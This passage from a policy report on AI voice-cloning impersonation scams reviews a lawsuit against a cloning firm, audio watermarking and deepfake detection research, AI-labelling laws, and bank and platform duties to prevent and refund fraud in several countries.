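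In the best-known lawsuit against a voice-cloning company, two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo for offering clones of their voices under invented names without proper permission. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their claim that copyright protects a voice itself, along with their false advertising claim, according to BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward* and Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025). He allowed claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices to continue, as well as a copyright claim over Lovo's use of Sage's actual recordings. Scam victims could not easily bring a similar suit, because they have no contract with the cloning service and would first have to find out which one the caller used.

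The actors may not collect anything either. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. In late May 2026 the judge paused the lawsuit, less than three weeks before a hearing on Lovo's latest motion to dismiss. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Lovo listed assets of $245,224 and liabilities of only $17,788. A company with assets nearly 14 times its listed debts ordinarily has little reason to liquidate, so the lawsuit probably influenced the decision. Those assets would provide little compensation in a class action, let alone for fraud victims. Shavell's analysis favours safety rules over lawsuits for cloning companies like Lovo that are too small to pay damages. A legal duty to check consent would have applied while Lovo was still selling voices.

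## Do watermarks, labels and detectors help?

Watermarks, labels and detectors help investigators and online platforms more than they help the person who answers an impersonator's call. If a service makes a voice clone it should have refused, software may still be able to recognise the audio as synthetic. But a warning reaches the victim in time only if the offender's tool marked the audio, the mark survives the call, and the victim's phone checks for it. Some detectors work on unmarked audio, but they make many more mistakes on fakes used in the real world than on those made in laboratories.

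### How does a watermark get into a voice?

AudioSeal, a free watermarking system from researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria, is the usual point of comparison in this field. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe how it works:

1. Adding the mark. A speech model produces a clip. A second neural network, the generator, then produces a very quiet sound of the same length, and the software adds the two together. If *s* is the speech and *δ* the quiet sound, the marked clip is *s* + *δ*.
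2. Keeping it inaudible. People do not notice a quiet sound beneath a louder one at the same pitch. Training therefore penalises the generator whenever the mark is too loud compared with the speech at that moment and pitch.
3. Making it durable. During training, the developers filter, slow down, compress and add noise to the marked clips, so that the mark can survive such changes.
4. Finding it. A third network, the detector, gives each of the 16,000 audio samples in a second a score between 0 and 1. If the average score for the clip is above a threshold, normally 0.5, the detector reports a mark.

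The mark can also carry a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values, to identify the version of the model that made the clip.

Unlike a watermark, provenance metadata is attached to the file and is not part of the sound. Under the main standard, C2PA, the software that creates or edits a file attaches a cryptographically signed record of what it did. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The record contains far more information than a watermark but is easier to lose. Ordinary audio processing can strip out metadata, according to *SoK*, a review of audio watermarking by Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025). A phone call doesn't transmit a file, so the record never reaches the person who answers.

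### How many false alarms does a 1% error rate produce?

A detector's quality depends on its detection rate, the share of marked (or fake) clips it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of other clips it flags by mistake. Raising the threshold for flagging a clip lowers both rates.

Suppose a phone company scans a million calls, and 100 of them use a cloned voice. A detector that catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls would flag 90 clones and 9,999 genuine calls. Customers would get about 111 false warnings for every true one and would soon ignore them. Catching every clone would add only ten correct warnings, and the 9,999 false ones would remain.

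The share of alarms that are correct is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the share of calls that are fake, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. When fakes are rare, *f* affects this share far more than *d* does. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that handles a billion clips a day, which would have to review a million by hand even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

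Scanning only calls that are already suspicious also helps. If a bank checked 1,000 such calls and 50 of them used cloned voices, the same detector would raise about 55 alarms, 45 of them correct.

### How many watermarks survive?

*AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic benchmark of audio watermarks, tested AudioSeal and two other schemes, Timbre and WavMark. On untouched clips, all three had false positive and false negative rates below 1%. The marks also survived filtering and echo, but several common kinds of compression removed most of them while leaving the speech clear. Some marks survived less well for speakers of one sex or of certain languages.

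Wen and colleagues extended the test to nine schemes and 22 kinds of distortion, using more than 200,000 watermarked clips. No scheme survived every distortion, and one simple edit defeated all nine with little loss of sound quality.

Studies from 2026 focus on neural codecs, which compress speech into a short code and rebuild it with a neural network. The rebuilt speech sounds much the same, but the inaudible watermark may be missing. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) compared AudioSeal and WavMark with a new scheme trained against two neural codecs. The table gives the share of watermarks detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

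| Distortion | AudioSeal | WavMark | New scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Sound above 4 kHz removed | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Opus compression, 32 kilobits a second | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Background noise | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| Room echo | 82% | 100% | 25% |
| Neural codec from AudioSeal's own training, low quality | 63% | 1% | 98% |
| Four other neural codecs | 1–2% | 0–2% | 63–84% |

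The new scheme holds up much better against neural codecs, including two it was not trained on, but worse against echo and the narrow frequency range of an ordinary phone line. It may therefore not be the best choice for a watermark that has to survive phone calls.

An audio watermark that survives one neural codec may not survive another. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), 55% to 91% of AudioSeal's watermarks survived one codec, depending on the codec's quality setting, and none survived another. The paper's own scheme scored at least 96% on the first codec and 7% on the second.

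Chu, Chen and Lu (2026), in *SSTMark*, tried to avoid the problem by putting the mark in the words. Their software transcribes the speech, replaces some words with synonyms and has a voice model read the new text. A secret key assigns each word a 0 or a 1, depending also on the word before it, and the synonyms increase the number of 1s. To find the mark, the software transcribes the clip and calculates

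*z* = (*p* − 0.5) / √(0.25 / *N*),

where *N* is the number of words counted and *p* the share that are 1s. With 65 ones among 100 words, *z* is 3.0, which unmarked text would reach by chance about once in 740 attempts.

On average, 90% of these marks survived compression, compared with 73% for Timbre, 63% for AudioSeal and 26% for WavMark. But the method needs long passages, and the test clips lasted about 40 seconds. With 13 ones among 20 words, the share is still 65%, but *z* is only 1.3, which happens by chance about once in eleven attempts. The cloned voice in Deborah Del Mastro's call spoke too briefly to carry such a mark.

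### Does a watermark survive a phone call?

The studies disagree about whether audio watermarks survive Opus, the compression format common in internet calls. Chu and colleagues detected almost no AudioSeal watermarks after Opus compression, and Liu and colleagues found that Opus defeated the schemes they tested, but Juvela detected every AudioSeal watermark. Bitrate is unlikely to explain the difference, because Juvela used 32 kilobits a second, which is between the 16 and 48 that Chu and colleagues used.

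The threshold is a more likely explanation. Chu and colleagues set it once, on clean recordings, and used it for every distortion. Juvela measured false positives on genuine clips after the same distortion, which in effect gives each distortion its own threshold. If Opus lowers the scores of marked and unmarked clips alike, a fixed threshold misses every mark, while an adjusted one still separates the two groups. Some codecs seem to raise scores instead. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) reports that after some of them, AudioSeal's threshold flags a large share of unmarked audio.

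The fixed threshold is closer to real use because a phone cannot detect every change made to a call's audio on the way. San Roman and colleagues also chose the best threshold for each kind of edit, so their average detection rate of 98% for AudioSeal is optimistic.

A watermark designed for calls can be more reliable. *StreamMark* (2026) reports that its detector read the hidden message with more than 99.89% accuracy after Opus compression.

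Watermarks are harder to recover when a call is recorded through the air. Wen and colleagues played watermarked clips through a laptop speaker and recorded them again. Only WavMark and Timbre survived at half a metre, and at 2.5 metres and beyond the messages recovered from most schemes were little better than random. The test used only five clips per scheme, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a victim who puts a suspicious call on speaker and records it with a second device may lose the watermark as evidence.

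### How well do detectors work without a watermark?

Other detectors look for unintended traces that speech models leave in audio, so they don't require the offender's tool to add a watermark. This matters because offenders can use free software that adds no mark, and because most people hear little difference between clones and real voices.

Detectors of fake audio do well on the collections that researchers build to test them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, mostly from social media, and used it to test three free detectors. It measured them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip, so guessing gives 0.5. The three had scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on their original test data, but scored 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58 on the flagged audio.

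Part of the problem was outdated training data. Detectors retrained on 60% of the collection correctly classified 82% to 86% of the remaining clips. They did worse on non-English clips, and much worse on clips with background music.

The December 2024 version of the best of eight commercial audio detectors was right about 89% of clips and caught 84% of the fakes. This implies that it also flagged about 7% of the genuine clips, which would mean about 70,000 false alarms in the example of a million calls. The test was harder than everyday listening because users had submitted clips that puzzled them. But when a clip's origin was unclear, the team relied partly on commercial detectors to label it as fake, which favours those detectors. The best commercial video detector was right only 78% of the time, which makes it a poor defence against a fake executive on a video call.

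Commercial tools have probably improved since. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), from the detection company Neural Defend, cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which 13 systems scored above 95%. But the free detectors also had near-perfect scores before they were tested on real-world fakes. *AUDDT* (2025) brought together 31 test collections and found that a single detector's performance varied widely between them.

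*Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors struggled with speech that had been through call compression and lost some of its data in transmission. Most detectors judge a complete recording, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), but a victim needs the warning during the first sentences of a call. According to the same paper, the main test collections contain no fakes from the newest speech models of 2024 and 2025.

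Where speech carries a watermark, checking for it is more dependable than using a conventional detector. San Roman and colleagues trained a conventional detector to recognise speech from one of Meta's voice models. It perfectly separated that speech from untouched recordings, but its accuracy fell to between 70% and 91% when software had also processed the genuine recordings. AudioSeal, a watermarking system, remained perfectly accurate in the same test.

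### Who adds the mark, and who looks for it?

A watermark warns a victim only if the cloning tool adds it, it survives the call, and the victim's phone checks for it. Suppose half of the clones used in scams come from services that add a mark, 80% of the marks survive the call, and one phone in ten looks for them. Then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 4% of the calls, would set off a warning. With these invented figures, better watermarks alone would achieve little, since even if every mark survived, only 5% of calls would set off a warning. An offender can also avoid watermarks by switching to a tool that doesn't add them. Wen and colleagues doubt that all makers of speech models will add marks, because this would require competing companies to cooperate.

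Each watermarking scheme also needs its own detector, so a phone would have to run one for every scheme in use unless the industry agreed on a single scheme.

Most known checks for AI-generated content happen outside phone calls. China requires online platforms to look for markers before they publish content, and some cloning companies offer tools that recognise their own clips. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classes watermarking as a defence that does not work during a call, because software usually adds and checks the mark offline. AudioSeal's detector is fast enough for live audio, so speed is not the obstacle.

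The need to keep the detector secret is a bigger obstacle. When San Roman and colleagues gave a simulated attacker a full copy of the detector, the detector's error rate rose by about 80 percentage points with little loss of sound quality. They therefore advise keeping it private. If millions of phones contained the detector, offenders could examine a copy. If phones instead sent calls to a company's server for checking, the company would have access to private conversations.

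Some researchers instead mark the genuine caller's speech. In Hao and colleagues' system, the caller's phone sends out ultrasound, measures its reflections from the moving mouth and jaw, and hides a mark based on those movements in the outgoing speech. The other phone checks that the mark and the words match. The team tested the system with 22 speakers and eight phone models, and it delayed speech by less than 200 milliseconds. *CallShield* (2026) describes a mark that works over ordinary mobile networks, using a secret key that both people agree on before the call.

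With these systems, the offender's choice of tool doesn't matter, because a missing mark is the warning. But both people need the same system, and an offender can explain away a missing mark, for example by posing as a kidnapped daughter calling from someone else's phone. A family that can arrange to share a key could also agree on a code word, which works on any phone.

### What do the labelling laws require?

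China, the European Union and India now require companies to label AI-generated content, mainly so that the public can recognise it online.

| | China | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | 20 February 2026 |
| Type of mark | A label people can see or hear, and a hidden one | A mark that software can read | A clear label and permanent metadata |
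| Main duty to check | Platforms, before publication | None in the marking rule | Platforms |
| Penalties | Platforms restrict, delete or ban | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Platforms can lose legal protection for users' posts |

China's labeling rules for AI-generated content go furthest. The Cyberspace Administration and three other departments issued them in March 2025 with a mandatory technical standard (Inside Privacy, *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, 2025). The rules require a hidden label in the content's metadata (AGORA, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025). Platforms must check for this label before they publish a post, and add a warning if they suspect that unlabeled content is AI-generated (Our Today, *China enforces new rules on labelling AI-generated content*, 2025). The rules also prohibit maliciously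 removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China further regulates AI-generated content*, 2025).

Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Douyin and Xiaohongshu among the companies that had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools by the time China's labeling rules took effect. The platforms also punish users who don't label AI-generated posts. Red Hot Cyber reports that penalties include reduced reach, deletion and account bans, and that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, also suspends users' earnings. These penalties matter to people who make a living from their audience, but hardly affect a fraudster with a new account.

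In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act to 2027 and 2028, but Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?* describes Article 50 as largely untouched. New generative systems, including voice-cloning services, have had to comply since 2 August 2026. Those already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to Compliance Hub. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* records that the European Commission had first proposed February 2027 for these older systems. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

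India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information". Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026) reports that platforms must ensure such content has clear labels and permanent metadata. *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026) explains that they must also remove content within three hours when the authorities ask. The deadline could get a fake celebrity advert taken down before many people see it, labelled or not, but it cannot stop an impersonation phone call that is over in ten minutes.

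It is too early to measure the effect of the European law. China's has been in force for 15 months, but counting labelled posts would reveal little about fraud, because fraudsters are the least likely to use labels. All three laws mainly bind companies that are willing to obey them. They could reduce impersonation indirectly by making marks standard in popular tools, so that careless offenders leave them unknowingly, but they do not require phone companies or banks to check for the marks.

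### Are watermarks better as evidence or as prevention?

Watermarks have the best chance of preventing impersonation on social media, where the platform can scan a file before anyone sees it. Investment scams, some of which use fake celebrity endorsements, account for most of the losses that the FBI labels as AI-related. If the main speech and video tools marked their output, and platforms refused marked adverts that use a celebrity's likeness without permission, scammers would at least have to change tools. False alarms would also be less of a problem, because platforms would need to scan only adverts and advertisers could appeal.

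There is a stronger case for using detectors to investigate phone calls afterward than to screen them live. An investigator can wait for the result, try several detectors and keep them secret. Fakes are also much more common among the recordings police examine than among calls in general. If half of 1,000 suspicious recordings were clones from services that add watermarks and the rest were genuine, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 450 clones and five genuine voices.

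A watermark is most useful if it identifies the customer who generated the clip. San Roman and colleagues tested whether AudioSeal's hidden number could identify a clip's source after editing. With 10,000 possible sources, it traced 56% of all clips to the right source and about 12% of the clips it detected to the wrong one. That error rate is too high to accuse anyone based on the watermark alone, but a cloning service that keeps records could check whether the suspected customer had generated those words on that day.

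A watermark is good evidence that a particular tool made a recording, although Liu and colleagues found that someone with full access to a watermarking system can forge its watermarks. A missing watermark proves nothing, because the offender may have used a tool that adds none, or transmission over a call may have erased it. Defendants and politicians should not be able to cite a scan that finds no watermark as proof that a recording is real.

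Using a watermark as evidence also requires a recording, and live calls are seldom recorded. Investigators had a recording in the fake Biden case, but the phone companies' records led them to Kramer. A watermark would help most when those records end at a foreign phone company and the cloning service still has the customer's payment details.

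## Do duties on banks and platforms reduce losses?

An impersonator can get round call signing by renting a number, consent checks by running free software, and text-message filters by using WhatsApp. But the victim still has to send money, usually through a bank or money-transfer company, which can see the amount, the destination and the customer's habits whichever tool produced the voice. A duty on the company also avoids the main weakness of punishment, because regulators already know which banks they license and can collect from them.

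A duty to refund victims gives banks a reason to stop fraudulent payments, and British figures suggest how strong that reason is. Before Britain made refunds compulsory, victims lost about £181 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the country's instant transfer system, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). That is an average loss of about 18p per £1,000 payment. A bank that had to refund all of it would save money by running a perfect check that cost 10p per payment, but not by making a £2 phone call to every customer. Banks therefore use software to pick out risky payments and save their staff's time for those.

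### What must British banks refund?

The British rule covers "authorised push payment" fraud, in which an offender tricks the victim into ordering a bank transfer. Banks already had to refund unauthorised payments, such as purchases with a stolen card, but not transfers that victims had ordered themselves. Many large banks had signed a voluntary refund code, and in 2023 its members returned 68% of the money their customers lost to this fraud. Firms outside the code returned 17%, excluding one that had its own refund guarantee.

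Refunds have been compulsory since 7 October 2024, on these terms:

- The sending bank must refund individuals, very small businesses and charities, normally within five business days and up to £85,000 per claim.
- The receiving bank must bear half the cost.
- The sending bank may deduct up to £100, and may refuse customers who did not take enough care, for example by disregarding its warnings. Neither exception applies if a customer's vulnerability made it harder to resist the scam.
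- Customers have 13 months to claim.
- Payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts do not qualify.

Charging the receiving bank was the biggest change. That bank provides the account the offender uses, and before the rule it generally paid nothing.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which wrote the rule, reports that victims got back 88% of the money in eligible claims in the first 18 months, or £316 million. Frontier Economics also counts scams that the rule excludes and puts the share at 65%, up from 54% before the rule. Individual firms refunded between 21% and 94%, though they also record cases differently.

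Britain's refund rule would not have covered Deborah Del Mastro, because she wired her money abroad, or Arup, because the company is far too large. The rule is better suited to the costliest type of impersonation in Britain, in which a caller posing as the police or the customer's bank asks for a transfer to a "safe account". Victims recovered 80% of these losses in 2025, compared with 20% when the offender posed as a chief executive, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*.

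### Did fraud fall after the rule began?

The regulator's evaluators and the banks disagree about whether fraud has fallen. Frontier Economics, a consultancy commissioned by the regulator, estimates that fraud over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted a 19% rise in 2025. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further 22% rise in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

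| Losses reported by UK Finance (£ million) | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as police or bank staff | 137.3 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
| Posing as another organisation | 77.5 | 57.3 | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| Posing as a chief executive | 12.7 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| Investment scams | 171.7 | 107.8 | 158.1 | 221.5 |
| All eight types | 583.2 | 459.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |

UK Finance and Frontier disagree mostly because they date frauds differently. UK Finance counts a fraud in the year the bank closes the claim, and Frontier counts it when the victim paid. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims banks closed in 2025 concerned scams from before the rule. With investment scams excluded and both datasets arranged by claim date, the two sources broadly agree.

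UK Finance objects that counting by payment date gives an incomplete picture. Frontier allowed for late reports by comparing only scams that victims reported within six months, but this leaves out most of the slow investment scams, the largest type by value. Late reporting can explain less of the 2026 rise than of the 2025 rise, because a growing share of claims concerns payments made under the rule.

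It is hard to tell whether the rule caused the fall that Frontier found, because it applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence is the difference between banks. The five that had received the most fraud for their size cut it by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Some of this difference would have appeared without the rule, since firms with an unusually bad year tend to move back towards the average. But many firms also told Frontier that the rule had prompted or sped up their new controls. One interviewee said the industry is more responsive "because we have to pay people out".

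The rule explains less of the fall in impersonation. Losses to the three impersonation types in the table fell by £130 million between 2021 and 2025, and about three-fifths of that drop came before 2024, when the rule was not yet final. UK Finance credits publicity campaigns and warnings during payment for the fall in police and bank impersonation. British banks also compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, which exposes a "safe account" that belongs to a stranger. UK Finance has no category for callers who pose as a relative, so nobody can tell from these figures whether cloned-voice distress calls became rarer.

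Some of the fraud moved to foreign payments and cryptocurrency exchanges. Losses on payments abroad, which the rule excludes, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule. Frontier estimates that banks spend £44 million to £56 million a year on complying with the rule and preventing fraud because of it. If slower-reported scams fell as much as the others, the saving is £18 million a year larger. If the rule also caused the whole increase in foreign losses, the saving is £39 million smaller. After both adjustments and the banks' costs, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year, before counting victims' distress. Frontier thinks the true figure is higher, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

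### Do refunds make customers careless?

Critics of compulsory refunds argue that people who expect their money back will take less care. The usual evidence against this is that banks reject only about 3% of claims for lack of care, and the share has been falling. But banks told Frontier that it is hard to reject claims on this ground even when they think a customer was careless, so the low rate is weaker evidence than it seems. The rate also depends partly on firms' own policies, since one firm used this ground in more than a quarter of cases and others never did.

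Public awareness is better evidence on whether refunds make people careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed, and only half of scam victims asked for their money back. People who do not know about the refund cannot become careless because of it, though that could change as the rule becomes better known. Banks also rejected only about 0.5% of claims by value as invented by the customer, although some banks suspect more invented claims than they can prove.

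The objection is most plausible for purchase scams, in which the buyer pays for goods that never arrive. These average £671 a case, and a shopper might take a chance on a cheap phone. The number of scam payments did rise in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in low-value types such as this. But Frontier found some evidence that offenders were getting victims to make several small payments instead of one large one, which raises the count without adding victims. The objection hardly applies to a parent who believes a daughter has been kidnapped, since the availability of a refund would not affect how calm or suspicious that parent is.

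### What do Singapore and Australia require instead?

Singapore makes banks and phone companies pay for scam losses only if they fail in a specific duty. Its Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. Banks must, for example, alert customers to outgoing payments in real time and offer a way to lock the account at any hour, and phone companies must filter texts containing known malicious links. A bank that fails in a duty bears the whole loss. If the bank complied but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer gets nothing under the framework.

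This gives companies a clear list of duties, but it covers only phishing, where the offender steals login details through a fake website and then makes the payment. It does not cover people who send money themselves after a cloned voice deceives them.

Singapore relies on the police to protect victims who pay of their own accord. Since 1 July 2025, police have been able to order banks to stop a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and borrowing if they reasonably believe the person is about to pay a scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it. The power is meant for people who refuse to believe warnings from their family, their bank or the police. It suits deceptions that last for weeks better than a call like Del Mastro's, which was over in five hours.

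In September 2025, police also ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook, to act against adverts and accounts there that imitated senior officials, partly by using facial recognition. Meta could be fined up to S$1 million for failing to comply. Victims lost S$242.9 million to scammers posing as officials that year, about S$72,000 a case. Most of these scammers used phone calls and WhatsApp, so an order about Facebook could prevent only some of the losses. The Singapore Police Force lists the orders to Meta, Apple and Google among the reasons scams fell again in the first half of 2026, but gives no separate figure for their effect.

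Total losses in Singapore are a poor guide to whether the measures worked. They rose from S$651.8 million in 2023 to S$1.11 billion in 2024, then fell by 17.9% to S$913.1 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they were again 17.9% lower than a year earlier. But four cases accounted for S$237.9 million of the 2024 total, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). Without them, losses in 2024 would have been about S$875 million, less than in 2025. The number of cases is a steadier measure, and it fell by 27.6% in 2025. Even so, scams that began on messaging apps and social media were already falling in the first half of 2025, before police had the power to restrict accounts.

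Offenders in Singapore have also begun to avoid bank transfers. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports at least 131 cases in which victims bought gold bars and handed them over, because gold is harder for the authorities to trace. Victims usually have to pay for the gold from a bank account, so an unusual payment to a gold dealer deserves the same suspicion as a transfer to a stranger.

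Australia has chosen the widest set of duties. Its Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) describes penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, a right for victims to sue for damages, and a proposal to refund verified losses below A$3,000 automatically. Automatic refunds make sense for small claims because investigating one can cost more than paying it.

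Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in 2025, but most duties will not apply until 31 March 2027, and more should follow by the end of that year, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. Companies had to join the complaints body by 1 September 2026. The national audit office, ANAO, records that the Treasury had identified 15 major delays by March 2026. Australians reported losing at least A$2.03 billion to scams in 2024, which could serve as a baseline for measuring the framework's effect. Without waiting for the framework, the financial regulator has secured a A$35 million penalty from a bank for failings in scam prevention, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*.

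### How quickly does a bank have to act?

Refunds protect the victim but leave the money with the offender, whereas a freeze can recover it. Under the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, a team checks whether a complaint meets its criteria, sends the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. For transfers abroad, the FBI's published criteria have required a payment of at least $50,000 made within the previous 72 hours, so Del Mastro's $5,400 would not have qualified.

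The $679 million that the team froze in 2025 was about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year, many of which were in cryptocurrency. Singapore's police recovered S$182 million in 2024, or 16% of reported losses. Neither the FBI nor Singapore's police break down their totals by how long victims took to report, so there is no official recovery rate for the first hour, day or week.

If offenders moved half of the remaining money out of reach every six hours, a freeze after six hours would save 50%, a freeze after a day about 6%, and a freeze after three days almost nothing. In reality some money sits in an account for days, as in the Crosetto case, and some leaves within minutes. Police forces could replace these invented figures with real ones, because each complaint normally gives the times of the payment and the report.

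Delaying a suspicious payment is safer than trying to recover it later. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Branch staff can also call the police when a customer seems to be paying under a fraudster's influence. UK Finance counts 12,034 such calls in 2025 and credits them with preventing £58.8 million in losses and leading to 136 arrests. That is about £4,900 in prevented losses per call, but the total depends on what the customers would otherwise have paid.

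These measures help only once somebody suspects a fraud, even if the bank responds within minutes of a report. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions*, 78% of the cryptocurrency investors whom the FBI warned in 2025 had not suspected one.

### Which checks help inside a company or a family?

The easiest check is to hang up and call the person back on a number already in the phone or the company's records. This works even against a perfect voice clone, because caller ID spoofing changes only what an incoming call displays, so a call to the real number normally reaches the real person. The check is unreliable if the number comes from the suspicious message or from anyone the caller recommends, such as the false lawyer in the alleged New York scheme.

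Many companies also require a second person to approve large payments, and the benefit depends on whether that person checks independently. If an impersonator deceives 30% of approvers, two who check separately would both be deceived in 9% of attempts. If the second approves because the first has already done so, the figure stays at 30%. Much the same happens if both attend the same fake video meeting. At the New York investment firm that nearly paid the alleged network, a separate department caught what an employee had missed.

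Families can agree on a code word, which an offender cannot get from online videos. But the relative has to remember it under stress, and a supposed kidnapper can refuse to let the child speak. Del Mastro heard the voice only briefly, so a quick call to her daughter or a text from another relative would have been more useful than asking the voice a question.

No published controlled trial appears to have tested code words or call-backs against cloned voices. The argument for them is based on how the scams work and on individual cases, including some in which a late call-back exposed the fraud. Companies could test call-backs fairly easily by training staff in some offices but not others, sending both groups a harmless fake request in an executive's cloned voice, and counting how many people call back.

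### What do platforms earn from scam adverts?

By the time a bank examines a payment, the victim already believes the fraudster's story. In investment fraud, that story often begins with an advert, sometimes with a faked celebrity recommending the scheme. UK Finance traces 66% of British transfer-fraud cases and 32% of losses to online sources. These figures rely on victims' reports, and the origin of a further 24% of losses in 2025 was unknown.

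The best evidence of what platforms earn from scam adverts comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained (*Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, reprinted in Gulf Times). In late 2024, Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue for that year, or $16 billion. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam adverts a day. China accounted for about $3 billion of Meta's 2024 revenue from adverts for scams, illegal gambling and other prohibited content (Fortune, 2025).

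Meta called the $16 billion estimate "overly inclusive" and pointed to progress in enforcement, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta made billions from scam ads, reports say; company disputes figures*. The estimate does include adverts for banned goods as well as scams, and there is no separate published figure for adverts with faked celebrities.

The documents also show that Meta banned suspected advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher prices to those below that threshold, according to PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads*. If the threshold is meant to minimize Meta's losses from mistakes, then banning one honest advertiser is as bad for the company as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. If a duty to compensate victims made each remaining fraudster cost Meta ten times as much, the same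 reasoning would lower the threshold to about 66%. More honest advertisers would also lose their accounts, so the duty would need to come with a quick way to appeal.

Higher prices make fraud less profitable and may drive out some scammers. But the platform keeps the extra money, so it has less reason to check whether its suspicions are correct.

To stop scams that use faked celebrities, Meta compares faces in suspicious adverts with the profile pictures of public figures, and blocks the advert if the face matches and the advert is a scam. This works whether or not the video carries a watermark, but it protects only people whose faces are in the system. Banks can also help, because they know which accounts receive stolen money. When UK Finance shared intelligence with a large platform in a test, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts. UK Finance does not give the platform's earlier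 detection rate, so the share it now catches is unclear. A 30% increase would raise a detection rate of 50% to 65%, but a rate of 10% to only 13%.

British banks want platforms and phone companies to pay part of the cost of fraud. This would save the banks money, but it also fits the economics of liability, because a platform can remove an advert before thousands of people see it, while a bank has to judge each payment separately. Britain was the only country to require refunds for this kind of fraud as of June 2026, according to Seers, and it requires them only from banks and other payment firms. Australia's platforms will face penalties and lawsuits from 2027, which should give the first national evidence on whether scam adverts decline when platforms are liable for them.

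## What do these records imply for policy on frontier-model misuse?

People misuse frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for propaganda and hacking as well as impersonation. The record on impersonation suggests that punishing misusers will prevent little misuse, and that imposing duties on the companies that run the models will prevent more. The record is a poorer guide to the worst misuse, because banks can sometimes return stolen money but nobody can reverse a successful attack on a hospital or power grid.

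These lessons come from phone calls and bank transfers. Nobody has tested them on frontier models, so applying them there is an inference. The table groups the measures by when they act and pairs each group with its closest frontier-model counterpart.

| When | Measures for frontier models | Counterpart in impersonation | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Testing, withholding a model, removing dangerous training material | Withholding a voice-cloning model | Binds everyone who would have used that model, but not its competitors |
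| At access | Identity checks, riskier functions only for vetted customers | Consent checks, know-your-customer checks | Turns away casual offenders |
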